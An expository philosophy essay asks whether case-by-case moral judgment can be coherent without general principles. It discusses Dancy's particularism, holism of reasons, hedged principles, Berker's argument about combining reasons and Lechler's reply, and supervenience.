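# Whether case-by-case judgment can be coherent without general principles

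## Judgment, principles and the kinds of coherence

Moral philosophers disagree about whether good judgment needs general principles. Generalists think that a person decides well by applying principles such as "keep your promises" to the situation in front of her. Particularists think that she needs only to see what matters in that situation, and that principles are at best an aid to seeing it. A common objection to particularism is that a person who decided every case on its own would have nothing to make her decisions coherent.

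A man misses a lunch he promised to have with a friend because he stops to take an injured cyclist to hospital. A woman breaks a similar promise because she stops to help a stranger change a flat tyre. Someone who hears both stories thinks that the man acted rightly and the woman wrongly, yet both broke a trivial promise in order to help a stranger. Is it incoherent to hold both verdicts?

The two verdicts do not seem incoherent. Both can be true, and the listener can answer anyone who objects by pointing out that the cyclist was hurt, while the driver was only late. The pair looks worse if she can think of no difference between the cases, or points to one that she would dismiss as irrelevant anywhere else. It also looks worse if she would have given the opposite verdicts a month ago and has learned nothing since. These are different faults, and it is not obvious that a judge needs principles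 to avoid them, or that having principles is enough.

### The case-by-case judge

In what follows, a case-by-case judge is an agent that decides each case by weighing its features, without relying on any general principle. This requires more than accepting that details matter, that moral decisions are not mechanical, or that even applying a rule often takes judgment. Chappell (2005), in a review of *Ethics without Principles* by the leading particularist Jonathan Dancy, lists these among the claims that people mistake for particularism although no one seriously disputes them. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, illustrates the claim about applying rules with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a park bans vehicles and someone has to decide whether a jeep that stands there as a war memorial counts as one. The decision takes judgment, but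 the judgment is used to apply a rule, and a case-by-case judge relies on no such rule. She may remember earlier cases and keep a few rules of thumb as reminders of what has often mattered before, as long as she could do without them.

McDowell's influential *Virtue and Reason* (1979) describes someone close to this. His kind person sees that the situation calls for a certain response, and she acts for that reason alone rather than from blind habit. She need not have the concept of kindness, as long as the action strikes her as the thing to do. Her kindness involves more than sensitivity to feelings, because sometimes what matters is one person's right rather than another's distress. To be reliably kind she must also notice when fairness should decide, and McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single complex sensitivity rather than separate skills.

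He would have had doubts about the word "weighing", because on his account a courageous person does not, in the circumstances, see the danger as a reason to run away at all, not even an outweighed one. "Weighing" must therefore be understood loosely here, to include cases where a consideration drops out altogether.

### Principles, standards and guides

Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes absolute from contributory moral principles. An absolute principle is a claim that every action of a certain kind is wrong, or right, overall. If "breaking promises is wrong" is an absolute principle, the man who broke a lunch date to drive the injured cyclist to hospital acted wrongly. A contributory principle is a claim that a feature always counts for, or always counts against, an action, though other features may outweigh it. If the principle is only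 contributory, the broken lunch date counts against what the man did, but the cyclist's injury may outweigh it.

When two principles about what is right or wrong overall conflict over an act, at least one of them must be false. If every lie were wrong overall and every act of saving a life were right overall, a single lie that saved a life would be both right and wrong overall, which is impossible. Contributory principles can conflict without either being false, but the judge must then work out whether the act is right overall. Someone who accepts only contributory principles is still a generalist, since particularists object to both kinds.

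Particularists do not object to every general sentence about morals. Väyrynen sets out what a sentence must do to count as a principle in this dispute. It must cover more than past cases. If "harming people is wrong" merely summed up the harm people have done so far, nothing would follow about what someone might do tomorrow. It must also be informative, which "murder is wrong" is not if "murder" just means wrongful killing. And it should pick out features that help explain why an act is right or wrong, not incidental facts, such as that it took place east of Hollywood.

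Principles can serve as standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, or as guides, which agents use to decide what to do. Ridge and McKeever illustrate the difference with a stock market example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in, but it is useless as a guide for an investor, who does better with "have a diversified portfolio". Many utilitarians treat their own principle, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, as a standard, and use simpler maxims about promises and theft for daily decisions. Kant intended his supreme principle to be both a standard and a guide.

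A case-by-case judge, by definition, does not use principles as guides. Her verdicts could still conform to a standard, even one that no good judge ever consults, much as a fluent speaker may follow a grammar she has never read. A philosopher can therefore believe that her verdicts fit such a standard and still admire the way she decides.

### From Aristotle to Dancy

In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns his students not to expect mathematical precision from ethics. Good things such as wealth and courage have ruined some people, he notes, so claims about them are true only "for the most part". In the second book, he says that reasoning cannot easily determine with whom a person should be angry, on what provocation or for how long. The answer depends on the particulars, and "the decision rests with perception". Ridge and McKeever describe Aristotle as the forefather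 of particularism, though scholars dispute whether he was a particularist himself.

The main modern traditions, by contrast, agree that general principles can capture what is right, though they often disagree about what that is. Kant held that morality rests on a supreme principle that reason can know without experience. In one version, a person must act only on maxims that she could will as universal law. The British utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick instead treated producing happiness as fundamental.

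Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought Kant's theory and utilitarianism were both too simple. He objected to Kant that anyone would break a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident. His contemporary G. E. Moore held the utilitarian view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. In reply, Ross imagined a case where keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, but Ross thought that hardly anyone would agree, and that only a much larger gap could justify breaking it. If so, a promise must have weight apart from the good that keeping it produces.

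Ross proposed a list of prima facie duties: to keep promises, repair wrongs, return services, distribute happiness according to merit, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid doing harm. Each is a contributory principle, and Ross believed that a mature person who reflects on them finds them as evident as the axioms of mathematics. But he could find no general rules for comparing their force in a particular case, and here he quoted Aristotle's line about perception. He therefore held that general principles identify what counts for or against an act, but that reaching a verdict is close to case-by-case judgment.

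Later writers separated these halves. R. M. Hare took from Kant a strong form of universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgment about one case be extended to every relevantly similar case, and argued that it leads to a kind of utilitarianism. McDowell instead drew on Aristotle to argue that however carefully a person wrote down her moral outlook as rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. Dancy went further than Ross or McDowell. He described the conclusions of his *Moral Reasons* (1993) as the mirror image of Hare's, and he rejected even Ross's contributory principles, citing the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

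McDowell saw that if no formula captures a person's outlook, he had to explain what makes her next decision a case of going on in the same way as before. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who is told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Nothing he had written earlier ruled this out, and neither did his sincere statement that he was adding 2 each time. McDowell argues that even in arithmetic, people go on in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what, not because their grasp of a rule works mechanically. Moral judgment without a formula depends on the same kind of shared sense, although the dependence is easier to see.

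That is a good argument against the idea that having a rule guarantees consistency. It is less persuasive as a proof that a judge loses nothing by having no rule. Nearly everyone agrees that 1004 is a mistake and can name the instruction the pupil broke. If a moral judge without a rule became inconsistent, her critics might have no such instruction to cite, and she might have nothing to check her verdicts against.

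### What particularists deny

Particularists hold that moral thought does not depend on a supply of moral principles, and generalists hold that it does. The boldest form of particularism is the view that there are no true moral principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents the usual motive for this view. Killing is wrong except in self-defence, but self-defence can itself be excessive, and the exceptions to the exceptions may have no end. Centuries of searching have also produced no principle that commands wide agreement. This is some evidence, but not much, since philosophers can fail to agree on a true principle and a long list of exceptions may still be finite. A more guarded form of particularism holds only that no one has good evidence that any moral principle is true.

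Dancy's later position, in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), is still more cautious. He claims that the possibility of moral thought and judgment does not depend on a suitable supply of principles, though some principles may be true and morality may even fall into a pattern that principles could describe. This claim is much easier to defend. If a generalist found one principle without exceptions, say that torturing someone for fun is always wrong, it would refute the boldest particularists but not Dancy.

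Chappell objects that the claim has now become too easy to defend, since people can obviously think morally without principles, and that the dispute should be about whether they can do it well. That seems right, and it makes coherence relevant, because someone whose judgments did not fit together would hardly be judging well, however perceptive they were about each case.

### Four kinds of coherence

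"Coherence" can mean several things here. In the weakest sense, a set of verdicts is coherent if all of them can be true together. Dancy points out that reasons for belief need only be consistent in this sense, and he sees no argument for requiring more of moral reasons. The verdicts on the two lunch promises easily meet this standard. To show that the listener's verdicts contradict each other, a critic would need a further premise that links the cases, for instance that they are alike in every respect that matters.

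A person is structurally coherent when their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, whatever their content. Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, contrasts this with responding correctly to reasons. Suppose a woman intends to keep her lunch promise and believes she must leave now to keep it, but does not intend to leave. Her attitudes clash, even if the promise was foolish and she would do better to stay at home.

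Stability is coherence over time. A stable judge decides the same kind of case the same way in March and in October, unless she has gained a reason to change. Drift is a failure of stability in which the way a judge decides cases changes gradually, for no reason she would accept.

Integrity depends on whether the judgments and actions belong to one agent who stands by her commitments even when doing so disadvantages her.

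A person might have one of these kinds of coherence and lack another. A man who has believed for thirty years both that every lie is wrong and that he was right to lie to the burglar is stable but contradicts himself. A magistrate who grows slightly harsher every year without noticing is not stable, though she may never hold two conflicting verdicts at once and her intentions may always match her beliefs. An employee who sincerely adopts the moral opinions of each firm that hires him may be free of contradiction throughout any one job, and stable if he never changes jobs, but people would still hesitate to say he has integrity.

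A bigot can be coherent in all four senses and still be wrong. But a judge whose verdicts were all true could not contradict herself, since truths never conflict, and she would need no principle to prevent it. Real judges make mistakes, however, and they cannot always tell which of their verdicts are mistaken.

The problem therefore has two parts. Is sensitivity to the particulars of each case enough to give a good but fallible judge all four kinds of coherence? If not, what is the least she would have to add? It might be a full code of principles or something much smaller, such as a habit of comparing each new case with the old ones.

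## How one consideration can count differently in different cases

Particularists describe how someone can judge a case without applying principles. She notices the features of the case and works out which of them are reasons here and whether each reason counts for or against the act (its valence). She then looks for facts that affect those reasons, usually without being reasons themselves. Enablers let a feature be a reason, disablers stop it from being one, intensifiers make a reason stronger, and attenuators make it weaker. Finally, she judges what to do overall.

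In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ridge and McKeever illustrate most of these roles with a joke. The fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark would also be offensive, this may disable the reason, so that the humour does not count in its favour at all. An unduly sombre mood may intensify the reason, because people need a laugh. If half of them heard the joke last week, that presumably attenuates the reason.

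### One promise in four contexts

Suppose a woman has promised to lend her car to a friend on Saturday. Ordinarily, her promise is a reason to lend it, and her wish to drive to the coast that day is a reason not to. The promise is a stronger reason if her friend turned down another car because of it, and a weaker one if they made the arrangement half-jokingly. She weighs these reasons and lends the car.

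Now suppose that the friend had threatened to hurt her unless she promised. Dancy would say that the threat disables the promise, meaning that the promise gives her no reason at all, not even a weak one that her plans for the coast outweigh. She could therefore keep the car even if she had no use for it.

In a third version, she promised freely, but the friend wants the car for a burglary. Here too, many people would say her promise gives her no reason to hand over the keys. On this view, a promise is a reason to act only if the act is morally permissible, so permissibility is an enabler.

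The fourth version develops an example that Dancy mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a promise not to keep one's next three promises. The woman's sister, who thinks she agrees to too many things, has made her promise this, and the promise about the car is the first of the three. If she had merely offered the car, lending it would break no promise. Because she promised it, lending it would break her promise to her sister, so the fact that she promised seems to count against lending it.

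This last version is less convincing than the others. A generalist can say that there are two promises and each gives a reason to keep it, one in favour of lending the car and the other against, so neither has changed its valence. And if a promise to do wrong gives no reason to act, the promise to the sister may have no force either, since keeping it would mean letting three people down. The threat and burglary versions support the claim that a promise can lose its force better than the sister version supports the claim that a promise can count the other way.

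A judge can consistently treat "I promised" as a reason in the first version and as no reason in the second if the judge can explain the change. Dancy accepts that when a feature counts in favour in one case and not in another, some further difference between the cases must account for it. Here, that difference is the threat. But Dancy denies that the explanation has to take the form of a principle.

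### Holism and atomism

The view behind these examples is the holism of reasons, on which a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. Its rival, atomism, is the view that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason wherever it occurs, and always on the same side. Dancy's argument for holism begins outside ethics. If something in front of a man looks red to him, that is normally a reason for him to believe that it is red. But suppose he believes he has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Now its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and it no longer gives him any reason, even an outweighed one, to believe that it is red.

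Dancy thinks that ordinary reasons for action vary in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. He argues that we should expect moral reasons to vary too, unless someone shows that they don't, because nobody can say confidently which reasons are moral and it would be strange if moral thinking had its own logic.

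The drug example is hard to dispute, but an atomist can accept it. How a thing looks is a reason to believe it has a certain colour only because of what usually causes things to look that way, so the reason is derived. Väyrynen points out in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that everyone can agree that derived reasons vary from case to case. Dancy gives a moral example on the atomist's behalf. The fact that his son Hugh expects him in London is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not, and an atomist can say that it is a reason only when Dancy has promised to go. The dispute is therefore about whether basic reasons also vary.

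Roger Crisp has suggested that virtues such as honesty, justice and generosity always count in favour of an act that shows them, even though telling the truth may not always count in an act's favour. Jonathan Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. A defender of Crisp's view could answer that helping a torturer to work in comfort is not really considerate, and it is not obvious how to settle the disagreement.

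Generalists have also objected that in many of the holists' examples the reason still counts but is outweighed. Perhaps the promise the woman made under threat counts slightly in favour of lending the car, and her reasons for resisting threats count much more heavily against. One test is whether acting against the reason leaves a duty to apologise or make amends, as it can when someone breaks a lunch date to help at an accident. Hardly anyone would think the woman owes an apology to the man who threatened her, which suggests that her promise had no force at all. But the test is not decisive, because outweighed reasons do not always leave such a duty. Väyrynen warns that our judgments about which reasons are disabled and which are only outweighed may be unreliable, and doubts that examples alone can decide the dispute.

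Jonathan Bennett, Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have defended atomism differently. They argue that holists mistake part of a reason for the whole. The woman's promise is only part of her reason for lending the car. The full reason includes that she promised freely, that nobody deceived her, that lending it is permissible, and so on. With all these conditions included, the reason doesn't change from case to case, because a promise made under threat is not an instance of it.

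Dancy answers that a condition for something's being a reason is not itself a reason. To persuade her to lend the car, her friend might say that she promised. He would not strengthen his case by adding that nobody had threatened her. Dancy says that someone who keeps adding conditions ends up with a long list that guarantees there is a reason somewhere in it, and he sees no argument that every reason must come with such a guarantee. Some of his opponents accept the distinction between reasons and conditions. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, agree that someone's reason to meet a friend for lunch is that he promised, not that he promised and is able to go, although he would have no reason to go if he could not. Another worry is that if reasons were such large collections of facts, the same reason would seldom occur twice.

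Dancy seems to be right about what people mean by a reason, but this matters less for consistency than one might expect. A judge who wants to treat promises consistently must check for threats every time, whether the absence of a threat is part of the woman's reason or a condition on it.

### Does holism support particularism?

Many particularists have argued that if reasons vary with context, no general principle can describe how they vary. Väyrynen and McKeever and Ridge deny that this follows, because a principle can include the context. Väyrynen's example is the principle that a promise to do something is necessarily a reason to do it, unless the person promised under deception or duress. This principle is fully general, but it is compatible with holism because it allows a promise to be a reason in some cases and not in others. Someone who accepted it could explain why the woman should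 lend her car in the ordinary case but need not after the threat.

Kant's ethics is not particularist, but it may still allow the same consideration to count differently in different cases. On McKeever and Ridge's reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative. Otherwise, it does not count at all.

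Dancy concedes that holism and principles are logically compatible. But he says that if reasons are holistic, it would be a kind of "cosmic accident" for them to fall into a pattern that principles could capture. Nothing about reasons would require such a pattern, so it would be odd to make searching for one the main task of moral philosophy.

McKeever and Ridge reply that whether such principles are accidents depends on what moral properties are. Suppose that being good just is being a pleasure without malice. Then pleasure is good except when it is malicious, as a holist would expect. But the principle that covers both kinds of case is no more an accident than the fact that water is always H₂O. Few people believe this theory of goodness, but the reply does not require it to be true. Dancy would have to rule out every theory of this kind to show that the principles are accidents, and holism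 alone does not rule them out.

Holism leaves largely open whether a good judge's verdicts would fit some finite set of principles. The worry that exceptions never run out supports particularism better than holism does, though the particularist Jonathan Dancy allows that we may eventually reach a long principle to which we can find no exceptions. Some generalists also argue that people could not learn moral concepts if there were no pattern to learn.

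Even if there are principles, holism would make it harder to compare cases. Väyrynen notes that if a broken promise made one act wrong, a broken promise may not count the same way in the next case, or combine in the same way with the other considerations there. This is a particular problem for the simplified examples that philosophers like to use, because they may leave out a condition that matters in real life.

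### Cruelty and shoelace colour

If no feature counts the same way in every case, perhaps any feature could be a reason in the right circumstances. Margaret Little, a leading particularist, has written that even the colour of a shoelace or the day of the week can matter morally if the story around it is rich enough. But cruelty surely has a closer connection to wrongness than shoelace colour does. McKeever and Ridge object that particularism threatens to "flatten the moral landscape" by leaving no deep difference between the two.

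McKeever and Ridge grant that shoelace colour can matter indirectly on almost any view. A utilitarian would care about it if the wrong colour would start a fight, and a Kantian would care if someone had promised to wear red laces. In these cases the happiness or the promise is the reason, and the colour matters only because it affects them. McKeever and Ridge think particularists must mean the stronger claim that shoelace colour can itself be a reason, just as pain can.

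Dancy answers that some features are default reasons, which "arrive switched on", though circumstances may switch them off. Other features count only if something in the context switches them on. When an act's causing pain counts against it, we do not need a further fact to explain why. We do need one if pain ever counts in favour of an act, perhaps because it is part of an athletic achievement. We would also need one whenever shoelace colour counted for or against an act.

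McKeever and Ridge argue that this distinction fails. Every reason needs at least one enabler, since nobody has a reason to do what she cannot do. Dancy could set aside such global enablers, which apply to all reasons, and say that a default reason needs no local enabler, meaning one specific to reasons of its kind. But McKeever and Ridge think this does not help, because any disabler can be redescribed as a missing enabler. Suppose pain fails to count against an act only when it is part of some excellence or is a deserved punishment. Then its being neither of these is an enabler. So any reason that can be disabled also needs an enabler. The only true default reasons would be ones that nothing could ever disable, and holists are trying not to rely on those.

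A particularist might reply that the absence of a disabler does not explain anything, just as we do not normally explain why a house is standing by saying that no earthquake has hit it. McKeever and Ridge answer that it can be a good explanation for someone who had assumed the disabler was present. If a man thinks a punishment was deserved, telling him it was not helps him see why the pain counts against it. That seems right, but it makes the distinction depend partly on what the listener already believes, and Dancy wanted a deeper difference between cruelty and shoelaces.

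Mark Lance and Little distinguish important features from trivial ones by what a person needs to understand. To see how pain could count in favour of a punishment, someone must already see that pain normally counts against acts, since that is why it can serve as a punishment. A person can understand the normal case without understanding punishment. McKeever and Ridge find this asymmetry interesting but deny that it supports this distinction. Deception is clearly important, yet in their view it never counts in favour of an act. In poker it stops counting against an act, and the reason to bluff is that bluffing helps one to win. Deception therefore cannot show the asymmetry, so the test would leave out a feature it was meant to pick out.

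In *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, Hicks (2014) argues that particularists never needed default reasons, because they never had to say that every feature can be a reason. Hicks defends a minimal particularism, on which no finite description of a case can guarantee that a feature counts a certain way, or that an act is right or wrong. This implies that any feature that is a reason in one case can count differently in another, but not that every feature is a reason somewhere. Even if infinitely many features matter, shoelace colour may not be one of them, just as there are infinitely many even numbers and seven is not one of them. Particularists can also reject utilitarian principles while agreeing with utilitarians that shoelace colour does not matter directly.

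This is a good reply to the objection as McKeever and Ridge state it, but it has a drawback. "Shoelace colour is never a reason in itself" is a general claim about morals, and Hicks recognises that some particularists will dislike it for that reason. Minimal particularism also leaves no deep difference in kind between causing pain and causing pleasure. Hicks accepts this, but says that the two play very different parts in actual human lives.

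A judge who decides case by case would need some limits on which features she considers, because any situation has countless features and she cannot check whether each one is a reason in that case. If she usually looks for pain and promises and ignores shoelaces, she is already using general knowledge about what is likely to matter. Particularists can accept this as long as she uses that knowledge only to decide where to look.

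### Principles with built-in exceptions

Several philosophers have looked for something between an exceptionless principle and a rule of thumb. One candidate is a hedged principle, a general claim that allows for exceptions but does not list them all. Three versions of the principle about lying show how much the hedge can vary.

In Richard Holton's version, if an act is a lie, and "that's it", then it is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes this one. If a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, a principle about saving lives supersedes the one about lying, so the clause is false and the principle does not imply that the lie is wrong. Ridge and McKeever's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Holton's view as principled particularism, on which for every moral truth there is a principle that explains it, but no finite set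 of principles explains them all. Holton therefore largely agrees with generalists that principles explain individual verdicts, but concedes very little to them about morality as a whole.

In Lance and Little's version, lying is wrong under privileged conditions. Conditions may fail to be privileged because something has gone morally wrong, as with the murderer, or because the generalization no longer has a point. In the board game Diplomacy, players agree to deceive one another, so a lie in the game is not even slightly wrong. Holton's clause does not obviously cover this case, since no rival principle has overridden the ban on lying. Lance and Little think such generalizations have explanatory power despite their exceptions. They therefore concede more to generalizations than Dancy, who treats "pain is bad" as a reminder that pain has often been bad before. But they do not think anyone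 could replace "privileged" with a complete list of conditions.

Väyrynen, a generalist, concedes the most in his 2009 theory of hedged principles, where the hedge refers to whatever explains why a feature matters when it does. Roughly, an act is wrong insofar as it is a lie, provided that it has whatever makes lies wrong. If lies are wrong because they abuse someone's trust, a lie in the game Diplomacy is a permissible exception because the players do not trust one another in that way. The principle identifies what its exceptions have in common without listing them.

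Some everyday generalizations allow many more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" are both true, although only a small share of mosquitoes carry the virus. Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles work like such sentences. If so, "pleasure is good" may have few exceptions, "stealing is wrong" may have many more, and the ban on torturing babies for fun may have none.

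A hedged principle would help someone stay consistent by making clear when she owes an explanation. If she excuses a lie, she must find something that makes the case exceptional, but she can condemn an ordinary lie without finding anything special about it. The principle would not settle hard cases, because she would still have to judge whether the hedge applies, and a dishonest judge could declare conditions abnormal whenever it suited her. Unlike the other versions, Väyrynen's also requires her to have some idea of what is wrong with lies.

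### Berker's argument

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, argues that particularists do not know what they mean by a reason, though the dispute so far has assumed that they do. He starts from a three-level picture that particularists share with many other philosophers. At the lowest level are the non-moral facts about an act, such as that it would break a promise. Some of these facts give rise to reasons, each with a valence and a weight. Together, the reasons determine whether the act is right or wrong.

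Particularists think that the step from facts to reasons and the step from reasons to verdicts both depend on context in ways that nobody could state in full. Holism concerns the first step. For the second, Berker introduces a combinatorial function, which takes the valence and weight of every reason in a case and gives the rightness or wrongness of each available act. Adding up the pros and subtracting the cons would be one such function. Particularists deny that anyone could write the true function as a finite formula, so they also deny that it is addition. Berker calls this view non-combinatorialism.

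Berker compares the result to a strange version of Newton's physics. In the ordinary version, the gravitational force between two particles depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a particle is the vector sum of the individual forces. In the strange version, the force between two particles can vanish or reverse when a third particle appears elsewhere, and no formula gives the total force from the individual ones. It would then be unclear what it means to say that one particle exerts a force on another in a certain direction. We couldn't infer how the second particle would move if no other forces acted on it, what would happen if that force were removed, or even which way the force contributes to the total. Berker thinks a particularist's "reasons" have the same problem.

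Dancy goes through four accounts of what a reason is. One of those he rejects says that a reason for an act is something that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. If a feature met that condition in one case, it would meet it in every case, so holism, the view that a consideration can count differently in different cases, would be false. Dancy compares this account to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone if nobody else had been on the field.

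Holists cannot define a reason in favour of an act as a feature whose removal would make the act less right, because removing one feature may change how the others count. Dancy gives the example of doing something for a friend. The friendship is a reason to do it, but if the other person were not a friend, doing it might be even better.

On a third account, a reason in favour of an act contributes to making it right. Berker argues that this makes sense only for certain ways of combining reasons. Suppose an act has two relevant features, and the numbers r₁ and r₂ represent the reasons they provide, positive for a reason in favour and negative for a reason against. The act with the highest total is the right one. The table applies four of Berker's formulas to a case where r₁ is −3 and r₂ is 1.

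| Formula for the total | Total without the first reason (r₁ = 0) | Total with it (r₁ = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | 1 | −2 |
| r₁³ + r₂ | 1 | −26 |
| r₁² + r₂ | 1 | 10 |
| r₁ × r₂ | 0 | −3 |

With the sum and the cube, the reason against the act lowers the total, as it should. With the square, it raises the total from 1 to 10, so a supposed reason against the act helps to make it right. With the product, it lowers the total here, but would raise the total from 0 to 3 if r₂ were −1. Berker calls a function quasi-additive if every reason always makes a discernible contribution in the direction of its valence. Of these four functions, only the sum and the cube are quasi-additive.

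Particularists can talk about reasons counting for and against only if the true function is quasi-additive. But most possible functions are not, and particularists say that nobody can write this one down, so it is unclear how they could know that it is quasi-additive. Berker compares them to someone who says that no finite formula captures a certain infinite decimal, yet is sure that a 1 never directly follows a 0 in it.

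Dancy prefers a fourth account, on which a reason favours an act and need not do so by making it right. Someone can think "there is this reason for jumping; so I'll jump" without first concluding that she ought to jump. Berker replies that some function must still map the reasons to the act they support, and that the same problem arises for that function.

Berker sees two possible responses for particularists. They could admit that there is a finite formula for combining reasons, but he doubts that many would. There would then be true principles about how reasons combine, and particularists would have to join the debates they hoped to avoid, such as whether an act must have the most reason in its favour to be right, or only enough. Berker thinks it would be better, though more radical, to stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. He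 finds this closer to the spirit of particularism, but particularists would have to give up their main argument, which was about how reasons work.

### Lechler's reply

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that a function can be quasi-additive even if nobody can state it in full. For example, one might simply add up the reasons in some contexts and first double the weight of every reason against in others, with no finite rule specifying which contexts are which. In both kinds of context, reasons in favour would still raise the total and reasons against would still lower it.

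Berker had anticipated a reply of this sort and argued that combining well-behaved functions can produce a badly behaved one. In his example, the total is r₁ + r₂, minus 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10, so a reason in favour with a weight of 10 lowers the total by 490. Lechler responds that only some combinations have this effect, and that doubling need not.

The doubling example needs a restriction that adding a reason must not change which rule applies. Suppose the only reason is one against an act, with a weight of 5, so the total is −5. If adding a reason in favour with a weight of 1 also triggered the doubling rule, the total would fall to −9. But some functions meet the restriction, and one is enough to show that quasi-additivity and non-combinatorialism are compatible.

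Lechler also questions whether particularists need to know that the function is quasi-additive. If reasons have combined this way in every case a judge has considered, she has some evidence that they generally do. And to make sense of the reasons in a particular case, she only needs to know how they combine in that case. This seems a fair answer to Berker's comparison with the decimal, because a judge who can see what each reason contributes to a case is like someone who can inspect some of the digits, even if she has no formula for the rest.

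A harder problem is that Dancy denies that reasons always behave in this way. He compares them to rats, because two that are supposedly on the same side may turn and fight each other. His example is the joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Each is a complaint, but together they may be less bad than terrible food in large portions. Lechler is not convinced, because if the food is terrible, small portions are no longer a reason to stay away.

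Lechler offers a better example. Some friends are choosing between a bar with live music and a bar with none. They learn that the musicians at the first bar are bad, which counts against going there. Then they learn that the band plays folk music, which they do not much like, so this also counts against going. But they mind bad playing less in folk music than in other kinds, and on balance they are now less reluctant to go. If the bad playing first has a weight of −6, and the folk music has a weight of −1 but changes the weight of the bad playing to −3, the total rises from −6 to −4.

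Lechler explains this by distinguishing two contributions that the same fact makes. Its direct contribution, as a reason, counts against going to the bar. Its indirect contribution, as an attenuator, weakens another reason against going, and in this case the indirect contribution is larger. Only the direct contribution has to match the reason's valence. Lechler adds that, for Dancy, a judge takes in one consideration at a time, and each may change the weight of those she has already considered. Berker's functions suggest instead that she first fixes the weight of every reason and then combines them.

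This seems enough to rescue the idea of a reason, but it does so by accepting that a reason for an act never directly counts against that act. This constraint is not a moral principle, since nothing follows from it about promises or pain, but a case-by-case judge still has to respect it. If the woman cited her promise as a reason to lend the car, and then held the same promise against lending it without being able to say what else it had affected, nobody could tell what she meant by calling it a reason.

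## When verdicts on different cases contradict each other

The verdicts "that act was wrong" and "this act was permissible" contradict each other only if some further claim links the two cases. Philosophers disagree about which linking claims a judge must accept.

*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) discusses a real example from Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's account of how people reason from case to case. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter running from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The mother admired him, but she knew the Nazis would murder her family if they found out it had sheltered him, so she reluctantly concluded that they should hand him over. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of them giving Marius up horrified her, and she could see no relevant difference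 between the cases, so she changed her mind about Jan.

Just before she changed her mind, she was close to accepting four claims:

1. My family ought to hand Jan over.
2. The family in Oslo ought not to hand Marius over.
3. There is no relevant difference between the two cases.
4. If there is no relevant difference between two cases, the same verdict is right in both.

Any three of these can be true together, but not all four. The contradiction did not determine which one she should give up. She gave up the first, but Paulo notes that she might have answered that the Oslo family should hand Marius over too. She could also have looked for a relevant difference between the cases. Marius being her son would not have been a relevant difference, because he would be a stranger to the Oslo family, just as Jan was to hers.

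Paulo thinks it is more natural to call the mother's inconsistency practical, because her responses to the two cases were opposed and would have led to incompatible actions if the cases had been the same. This may describe her state of mind better, but it still requires a link between the cases, since opposite responses are a problem only if the cases are similar enough to call for the same response.

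### Supervenience

The weakest plausible link between cases is supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it matched the first in amount, method, consequences and every other non-moral respect. Sidgwick thought we have to put up with some arbitrary variation among physical facts but cannot accept it in what is right and wrong.

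Hare once used "particularism" to mean the denial of this thesis, but today's particularists generally accept it. In *particularism and coherence*, Levine goes slightly further, holding that two situations with exactly the same morally significant features call for the same response. Levine thinks that morality has little coherence beyond that, and that people who want all their judgments to follow from a few premises end up distorting the cases.

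Supervenience almost never shows that anyone is inconsistent, because any two real cases differ somehow. The man who stopped for the injured cyclist and the woman who stopped for the flat tyre broke promises to different friends on different roads. A listener who excused the man but not the woman because his friend's name began with T would not violate supervenience, which doesn't specify which differences matter. She would violate it only if she gave different verdicts on two cases that were alike in every way. This can happen with imaginary cases, or when an examiner unknowingly marks two copies of the same essay and passes only one.

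The philosopher James Klagge distinguishes supervenience as a claim about the world from supervenience as a claim about judgments. According to the claim about judgments, the examiner would have made a mistake, as would anyone who treats apparently identical circumstances as morally different. The Stanford entry lists four things the mistake might be: at least one judgment is false, at least one is unjustified, the judge is misusing moral words, or the judge is judging in a morally objectionable way. A judge can make an unjustified judgment without contradicting herself, so showing that her verdicts are consistent does not show that nothing is wrong with them.

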